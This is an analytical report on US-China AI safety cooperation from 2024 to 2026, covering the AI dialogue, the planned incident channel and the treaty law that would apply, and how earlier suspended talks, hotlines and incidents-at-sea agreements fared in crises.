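# Great-power war and the breakdown of international AI safety cooperation

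## AI safety cooperation between rival powers, and how war could end it

AI safety cooperation is any arrangement between states to reduce dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments may talk about the risks, warn one another of accidents, test systems together, agree on limits, or check that everyone follows them. The dangers include AI models that help criminals or terrorists attack computer networks, military AI that starts or escalates a conflict by mistake, and rogue AI, meaning a system that neither its developers nor any government controls. These dangers cross borders, so even governments that compete in almost everything else have a reason to cooperate on them.

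The United States and China matter most to AI safety cooperation because their companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Their rivalry is also the one that could most plausibly turn into a large war, probably over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. No war between leading AI states has happened, so the evidence on how one would affect AI cooperation comes from other fields, such as nuclear arms control, river treaties, military hotlines and scientific exchange. How well those cases apply depends on what AI cooperation consists of, which in December 2026 is mostly statements.

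### Five kinds of cooperation

Talks are the most common kind of cooperation. Diplomats use "Track I" for official talks between governments and "Track II" for unofficial talks between experts who may advise those governments. An incident channel is a standing way for one government to warn another quickly that an AI system has caused or may soon cause serious harm. It is a specialised hotline, which is any direct link between leaders, ministries or militaries for use in a crisis. In joint testing, specialists from two states examine the same model, or run the same tests on their own models and compare results.

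A red line is a specific act that states agree not to commit or permit, such as letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with compute, the computing power used to train and run models, because inspectors could in principle visit the large data centres it depends on and count the specialised chips inside.

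Only the talks and one red line fully exist between the United States and China. The two governments plan the incident channel and some exchange on testing, but they have announced no verification.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets the choice of agencies as a sign that the two governments had different ideas of what the talks were for. Beijing seems to have treated them as one pillar of the wider relationship, rather like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted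 a specialised channel for managing risk.

Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that China's account of an August 2024 meeting between its senior diplomat Wang Yi and the US national security adviser Jake Sullivan pointed to a second round of talks, but the round never took place. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did affirm in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Then the US administration changed, and the Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped to lead it both ended. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

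President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap in official talks, at least on paper. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no details of scope or timing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and expected them within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took four months to begin. Over the summer the two sides had still not settled who would attend or where, and Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical talks, not political ones.

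Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The negotiators did not discuss export controls on AI chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

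Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then announced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both announcements, which differ in small ways. In the American version, the countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by" November; in the Chinese version, they "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in" November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and according to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's list, published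 in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference in names probably matters little. A bigger gap is that neither text defines an "incident", so officials in either capital would have to guess which events oblige them to send a warning.

The channel has moved slowly since. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Washington was still about to propose the system, a week after both governments had announced agreement on a channel. Discussing the channel at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent promised prompt notice of serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He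 gave no start date or procedure for handling an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

The most recent step came in Shenzhen on 19 November, and it is the one on which the two governments' accounts differ most. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his remarks. He described the rule as covering "any military decisions" in one sentence, but only the launch of a major military operation in another. A drone that picks its own target would break the wider rule but perhaps not the narrower one.

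China's account includes neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Beijing may have accepted the rule privately and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. The public evidence fits both explanations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

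This is how the arrangements stood in early December 2026:

| Arrangement | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Affirmation by both presidents | In place as a statement; no means of checking |
| AI Dialogue (September 2026) | Entry in each government's list of summit outcomes | Operating, barely: one round in New York, another due in November |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Entry in the same lists | Announced; no start date or procedure |
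| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Promise to conclude one "as soon as possible" | Announced in September |
| Exchange of model-testing practices | Remarks by Bessent | Announced as a plan |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Remarks by Bessent | Absent from China's account |
| Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies (2026) | Text with both countries' signatures | Signed |

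Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the New York round. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report mentions a November session. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles around a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. The Carolina Principles are the only signed text in the table.

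Wider groups of states also pursued cooperation in 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, and The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China had signed. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The United States and China could both join, since they belong to the G20, but the Compact is so far only a proposal.

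### Six routes from conflict to the end of cooperation

Governments cancel talks to punish each other. This is a form of what diplomats call linkage, making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another. Governments can use talks this way because cancelling them does them little harm, the other side notices at once, and both can resume later. China cut off several lines of talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2022. In Shenzhen, Xi raised AI safety and Taiwan in the same meeting, and on Taiwan he urged Washington to avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing saw the earlier AI talks as a pillar of that relationship, AI talks are an obvious choice to cancel when the relationship deteriorates.

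The negotiators have tried to keep AI safety separate from some disputes. They left chip controls out of the New York talks, and Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations, so the same two officials would have to handle a tariff fight.

The physical danger of war matters for cooperation that puts people on the other side's territory. Officials can hold a dialogue by video, but an inspector who counts chips in a data centre has to be there, and in a war that data centre might be a target, since militaries run AI on the same kind of hardware as everyone else. This danger doesn't yet threaten cooperation between the two countries, because they have no inspectors to withdraw. It would if they agreed to the on-site checks that a serious limit on frontier AI would probably need.

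Sanctions affect companies and individuals more than governments. Once the US Treasury puts a foreign firm on its main sanctions list, Americans generally may not deal with it without a licence, and cautious lawyers and banks tend to steer clients away from anything connected to it. Around the May summit, Washington sanctioned Chinese firms over satellite imagery that helped Iran strike US forces, and Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Beijing ordered companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A firm that does business in both countries then faces contradictory orders.

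AI developers could easily end up in that position. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including the AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the charge groundless. If Washington sanctioned those firms, an engineer at an American lab who found a dangerous flaw in both countries' models might need a government licence to warn the sanctioned developers. Official talks would face less legal risk, because US sanctions rules usually exempt the government's own business.

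Secrecy would weaken cooperation even if nobody cancelled an agreement. A useful alert contains details: which model failed, what it did, which weakness allowed the failure, and whether the operators have regained control. In peacetime those details help the other side protect itself, but in wartime they show it how to attack the sender. The firms that build the models also hold most of this information, and Lim and Kok noted that private companies have no part in the proposed system. A government at war could classify what its companies know, and the channel would then carry no useful information.

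Other cooperation ends because nobody maintains it. An agreement with a fixed term expires if the parties are not on speaking terms when the date arrives, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in February 2026. The published descriptions of the AI Dialogue give no end date, but each session depends on officials arranging the next one. The Geneva talks ended this way without a war. A second round was in prospect, but an election intervened and the officials responsible left. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. In their reading of the record, such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

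Loss of trust matters most for red lines, because a target cannot tell a missile that an officer approved on a machine's advice from one that no officer approved. Each government must therefore trust the other's promise, and a war would leave little trust, especially if it began with a surprise attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. An incident channel is meant to correct that mistake, but a government that expects lies may dismiss the correction. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. That seems right for setting up a system, but using it in a war would require more, and it is uncertain whether Beijing would even answer.

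### What the law says about treaties and war

Under modern international law, war does not automatically end a treaty. The fullest statement of this rule is the draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, adopted in 2011 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not in itself terminate or suspend a treaty, whether between the warring states or between one of them and a state outside the war.

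If the treaty has a clause on wartime, that clause determines what happens next. If not, lawyers interpret the text in the ordinary way and weigh the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties against the scale, intensity and length of the conflict. An annex lists types of treaty whose subject implies that they continue at least in part, including treaties on the laws of war, borders, human rights, shared rivers and the environment. The list does not include arms control treaties, the closest parallel to an agreement limiting AI.

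Under the International Law Commission's draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, a state that wants to leave or suspend a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties, who may object. A state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with defending itself, but an aggressor may not suspend one if it would benefit from doing so. In a war over Taiwan, both Washington and Beijing would claim to be the defender, so the rules on self-defence and aggression would settle very little during the fighting. The draft articles are also not binding, since the UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 but did not turn them into a convention.

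The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main code on how treaties begin and end, does not settle how war affects them. It does cover breach. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The party responding to the breach should normally give three months' notice. Suspension halts performance but leaves the treaty in existence. Withdrawal means leaving by the agreed procedure, and expiry means that the term has run out. Some governments have also put agreements "in abeyance", a status not found in the Convention. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

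Most AI arrangements are not treaties, so little of this law applies to them. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The US-China record consists of presidential affirmations, entries in lists of summit outcomes, and one minister's account of a conversation. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it excludes national defence, and of the two countries, only the United States signed it.

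Either government could therefore stop answering the incident channel on the first day of a crisis without giving notice or breaching a treaty. Informality also has an advantage, since the two presidents could restart the dialogue in May 2026 without legislative ratification. To give the channel legal standing in a war, they would have to put it in a binding text with a clause stating that it operates during armed conflict. The September announcements contain no such clause.

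## China's suspension of talks with the United States, 2022 to 2026

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. According to China Daily, China's embassy in Washington said Beijing had warned well in advance that the trip would disrupt cooperation. Beijing responded with live-fire exercises around the island and, on 5 August, with eight measures curtailing its cooperation with the United States. The episode is a close analogy for AI talks, because it involved the same two governments and much of what Beijing stopped was dialogue, but it is a weak guide to the effects of war because the two militaries never fought.

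### The eight measures

*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three military channels that China cancelled and five fields in which it suspended cooperation. Most of these later resumed, some much sooner than others.

| Channel | 5 August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders, who direct forces in a region | Cancelled | Call in September 2024 |
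| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings, on safety at sea and in the air | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Charter flight in mid-2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | No clear date |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear date |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Working group in January 2024 |
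| Climate talks | Suspended | Envoys met in July 2023 |

Beijing left many ties with the United States in place. Goods trade between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion that year, and the embassies stayed open. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the channels between the presidents and between their senior foreign policy advisers also survived. He told Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, that Beijing had cut the lower-level dialogues, which are more scripted but better at building understanding over time. AI safety talks between officials and specialists are much more like those dialogues than the senior channels.

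In several cases, Beijing seems to have suspended talks that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. Mexican cartels make fentanyl, the drug behind most American overdose deaths, largely with chemicals from China, so counternarcotics work mainly helps the United States. Repatriation matters to Washington because it cannot easily deport Chinese nationals whom China will not take back. Climate diplomacy was a priority for President Biden, and the next UN climate summit was less than 100 days away at the time of the suspension. Xi held that China would set the pace of its own climate policy, and Bland's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* reports that he repeated this position while the American climate envoy was in Beijing in 2023.

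The military channels also fit this pattern. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast far more often than Chinese ones operate close to America's, so rules for safe encounters make American operations less risky. Freeman and McFarland (2026) explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Beijing sees such rules as legitimising the operations it wants to stop. The title refers to the Chinese metaphor for these rules, a seatbelt that encourages the driver to speed.

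Legal assistance fits less well, because Beijing also wants help from American courts and police, for example in pursuing officials who fled abroad with stolen money. Beijing also can't have chosen what to suspend solely by how much Washington wanted it, or it would have restricted trade, which American companies wanted very much. But trade restrictions would have hurt Chinese exporters too, and Beijing seems to have looked for measures that would hurt the United States more than China. It did halt some fruit and fish imports from Taiwan, where trade restrictions would do more harm to the other side than to China.

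### What it took to resume

Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022 and agreed to let senior officials work together on climate change again. The recovery stalled in February 2023, when the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing and a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Formal climate negotiations resumed only when the US climate envoy, John Kerry, visited Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023, eleven months after the suspension. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, met again at Sunnylands in California from 4 to 7 November, according to the joint statement published by the USC US-China Institute.

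Military and counternarcotics cooperation resumed only after another summit. At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, the presidents agreed to restore the three military channels and set up a counternarcotics working group. They also agreed to hold government talks on AI, which led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024.

In return, the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute run by China's police ministry from the Entity List the day after the summit. The list names foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence, and Beijing had called the institute's listing an obstacle to anti-drug work. Defence contacts faced a separate obstacle, because Beijing would not let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart while Li was under US sanctions. Washington did not lift the sanctions, and the obstacle remained until Beijing dismissed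 Li in October 2023.

Freeman and McFarland find that in earlier crises, too, China suspended contacts while tension was high and negotiated their return afterwards, sometimes with a new agreement added. For example, the talks that led to the first presidential phone link, announced in 1998, began after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. Based on this record, a Chinese suspension of AI talks would probably not be permanent, but it could easily last a year or two. Climate negotiators were able to pick up more or less where they had stopped when they resumed talks in July 2023, but this would be harder for AI negotiators because frontier AI changes a great deal in a year or two.

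### Arms control talks, July 2024

The two governments held a rare round of talks on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, shortly before Woodside, but no second round followed. On 17 July 2024 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" discussing one, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged "the political atmosphere". According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin held the United States wholly responsible but offered to keep communicating if Washington respected China's "core interests".

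*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, together worth just over $1 billion, that the US government approved between December 2023 and June 2024. They included parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle a target area before striking. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April 2024.

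The sales to Taiwan were real, but they may not fully explain the suspension. Lin announced it in response to a questioner who mentioned that American officials had been complaining for weeks that China was declining a new round and had not responded substantively to their proposals. China had apparently already refused in private, and Taiwan gave it a public justification. It also had little to gain from the talks, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States and it relies on secrecy to protect it.

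Beijing was also selective. It suspended nothing else that day, and the theatre commanders held their first call two months later.

### Why the AI talks lapsed

The AI talks formally continued after the July 2024 suspension, since China was still referring to a second round the following month. Yet 28 months passed between the Geneva talks and the next official round, about eight of them under Biden and twenty under Trump. Xiao points out this gap but does not explain it, so its cause has to be inferred.

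The least likely explanation is that China deliberately cut off the AI talks. When Beijing suspended other talks in August 2022 and July 2024, it announced the suspensions and named the offence, since a punishment works only if the other side knows about it. It made no such announcement about AI. Beijing could still have refused quietly, as it did for weeks with the arms control talks before saying so, but its willingness to mention a second round of AI talks in August 2024 counts against that.

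The change of government in Washington explains more. The officials behind the Geneva talks left, and the new administration was hostile to international AI governance in general. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. That spring the two countries fought a tariff war. The talks have since resumed, but the administration is still hostile to global governance. After the September 2026 summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

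But the change of government cannot explain the first eight months, when neither side seems to have wanted a second meeting enough to set a date. Beijing's interest still looks moderate, and Xiao complains that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

Interest in the dialogue returned when the danger became more concrete. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The next month, the presidents agreed to talk. This supports the view that the dialogue had lapsed through neglect. Neglect is in one way more worrying than a suspension, which at least has a stated grievance that diplomats can negotiate over.

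### The disputes of 2026

A dispute over Chinese AI models threatened the new dialogue before it started. On 22 July US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained its Kimi K3 model on the output of Anthropic's stronger Fable 5. Bessent said sanctions were possible. The Commerce Department was separately investigating whether Moonshot and others had trained models on illegally obtained American chips. The consultant Paul Triolo warned in Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and Xi's September visit to Washington.

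China's commerce ministry called the accusations "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Over the summer, a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned Claude internally. On 8 September, twelve days before the talks, the three US agencies that accused Chinese firms of copying added that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

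The talks went ahead anyway, probably in part because Washington had accused the firms without imposing the heaviest penalty. Zhou (2026) pointed out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as late as mid-October, Washington had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation. The timing probably helped too, since Xi's visit was four days away and neither president would have wanted a public collapse just before it.

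The AI talks may have been protected from suspension mainly by their place on the trade agenda. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman saying that the dialogue was part of the two sides' eighth round of trade consultations, which also dealt with tariff cuts and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Beijing could not have cancelled the AI dialogue without disrupting negotiations it wanted for its own economy, and it had spared contacts of that kind in 2022. The AI talks would lose this protection if the trade talks ended.

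The United States took further measures after the summit. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). The US government also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested strongly but, in the same statement, asked the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described it as warm, with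 a brief hug.

Taiwan may explain the difference between 2022 and 2026. China announced both suspensions over Taiwan, while the disputes of 2026 were over technology and money. If this pattern holds, AI talks can survive a lot of commercial hostility but would be among the first to be suspended in a crisis over Taiwan, which is the crisis most likely to lead to war.

One exception came in 2014, when China suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the military. This case resembles 2026 more closely than the Pelosi visit does, because the dialogue was technical and the dispute was about theft. One difference is that the 2014 charges were against individuals linked to the Chinese state, while the 2026 charges were against companies. An American indictment of Chinese officials for copying AI models would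 test whether that difference matters.

### Should safety talks stand apart?

Beijing argues that talks depend on a political basis, which the United States breaches when it arms Taiwan or sends senior politicians there. In its view, Washington cannot damage China's most important interest and expect cooperation on other issues to continue. Xie told China Daily (2022) that the United States was fully responsible for the halt in climate work. The embassy added that China would still cooperate on climate through multilateral bodies, and that the United States could not speak for the whole world. Beijing can also point out that Washington puts off talks over political disputes when it suits, as Blinken did when he postponed his trip over the balloon.

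American officials replied that some problems are too dangerous to use as leverage. Kerry said no country should withhold progress on "existential transnational issues" because of bilateral differences, according to *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. White House spokesman John Kirby told reporters that China was "punishing the whole world" (Taipei Times, 2022). When Beijing put off the nuclear talks two years later, the State Department said that linking them to arms sales raised the risk of an arms race.

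The American argument for keeping such talks out of disputes is stronger on the merits when an accident would hurt both countries, as a nuclear misunderstanding would and a rogue AI probably would. In practice, though, a channel stays out of disputes only if both governments believe they benefit about equally from it. If one pleads for the talks to continue, the other learns that it can use them as leverage.

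American advocates of AI talks sometimes make this worse. In July 2026, Chow reported in a Hong Kong newspaper that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, had defended the dialogue as a way to see where China is going with AI and what its vulnerabilities are, "much less how to exploit it". That is a sensible way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it good reason to regard the talks as a favour to the United States.

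## Hotlines and incidents-at-sea agreements in real crises

The talks that China suspended in 2022 were scheduled meetings, and officials could restart them a year later with little difficulty. The planned AI incident channel is meant for the first hours of an emergency, so it is of little use unless somebody answers. Hotlines and naval safety agreements are the best evidence on whether rivals answer. The American record with Moscow is a good analogy in purpose, because both governments feared misreading each other, but they never fought a war directly, so it is evidence only about crises. The American record with Beijing involves the same two governments as the AI channel, and it is much worse.

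### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to encode, send and translate. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles, partly to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August.

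The link used teleprinters rather than telephones. Machines in the Pentagon and in Moscow exchanged encrypted text over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Leaders speaking through interpreters might mishear each other or answer in anger, whereas text would "allow time to carefully read and then respond", a phrase Freeman and McFarland quote. Operators tested the link every hour to find any fault before a crisis.

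Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful was probably one that Johnson sent on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers were launching aircraft towards the fighting. Before Soviet commanders could reach another conclusion, Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going to the ship. An AI incident channel would serve the same purpose, letting governments explain alarming actions that have innocent causes. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

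In the war of October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Nixon replied on it. The next night, Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the region unilaterally. He sent the threat through the Soviet ambassador, and Washington put its forces on worldwide alert before replying. Neither government used the hotline for this exchange, the most dangerous of the war, even though it was working.

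Freeman and McFarland count dozens of uses of the hotline during the Cold War, and in 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". Washington and Moscow later added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange written notices around the clock on matters such as missile launches. In 2013 they extended this system to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. The system is probably the closest existing model for an AI channel. Most of its traffic is notices that agreements require, so staff can send them without a new decision from their leaders each time.

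### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and their captains sometimes risked collision to make the other ship turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The two navies negotiated rules for such encounters, and John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval chief, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

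Under the agreement, a ship that shadows another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and ships must not manoeuvre through the other side's formations. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains announce what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft, with short coded signals that officers can understand without a shared language. The negotiators set no minimum distance and left captains to judge what was safe. They also put no limits on how many ships either navy could have or where it could sail.

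Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the past year's incidents, and naval attachés handled complaints in between. Diplomats stayed mostly in the background and the press heard little. The officers had a professional interest in keeping their crews alive, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. The meetings were not entirely separate from politics. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Washington restricted the social programme for the Soviet delegation, and the meeting did not take place on schedule.

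The Incidents at Sea Agreement faced its hardest test early, in late October 1973, when about 60 American and more than 90 Soviet vessels were in the Mediterranean, many within range of each other. The agreement mostly held. No ships collided and neither navy fired, but Soviet ships spent several days rehearsing attacks on the American carriers, which strained the ban on simulated attacks. Captains could follow the rules on safe distance and still prepare to sink each other's ships. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) places the agreement among the measures that Washington and Moscow took to avoid miscalculation, and the 1973 crisis supports that modest description.

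The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, so it does not lapse if the two governments stop talking. Neither has announced that it is leaving, but they say little in public about the yearly reviews, and conduct has worsened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

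### American and Russian forces in Syria and Ukraine

In October 2015, when the United States and Russia were both bombing targets in Syria, their militaries agreed on flight safety rules and opened a hotline between an American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian base in Syria. Officers on both sides used it routinely. After American missiles hit a Syrian air base in April 2017, Russia announced it was suspending the arrangement, but working contact soon resumed.

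In February 2018 several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post near Khasham in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the force was not Russia's. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers, and the two armies avoided a direct fight. The call worked because Moscow was willing to disown the force. A government whose own AI system was attacking a rival would have to disown it in a similar way, and might be much less willing to do so if the system were valuable.

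The line over Ukraine has had less use. The Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry opened it on 1 March 2022, a week into the invasion, and by late that year American officers had used it to raise only one concern, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure. In the first weeks of the war, Russia's defence minister and its top general declined calls from their American counterparts. Officers in Syria had an everyday reason to call because American and Russian pilots shared the same airspace, but American pilots were not flying over Ukraine.

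### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China have negotiated plenty of links. They announced a presidential phone line in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* describes the defence link as a procedure more than a phone. One capital sends a request for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or longer to respond, though nothing stops them from talking at once. Most American attempts to reach Beijing in a crisis have gone badly:

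| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American planes bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | An answer after 12 hours |
| 2009: Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | US officials telephone | Nobody picks up; officials talk some 24 hours later |
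| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The Americans radio the ship | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart | The call goes through |
| 2022: Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, try to call | Neither reaches his counterpart |
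| 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin requests a call | China's defence minister declines |

The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted greetings on Chinese holidays. But when the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and "nothing would happen".

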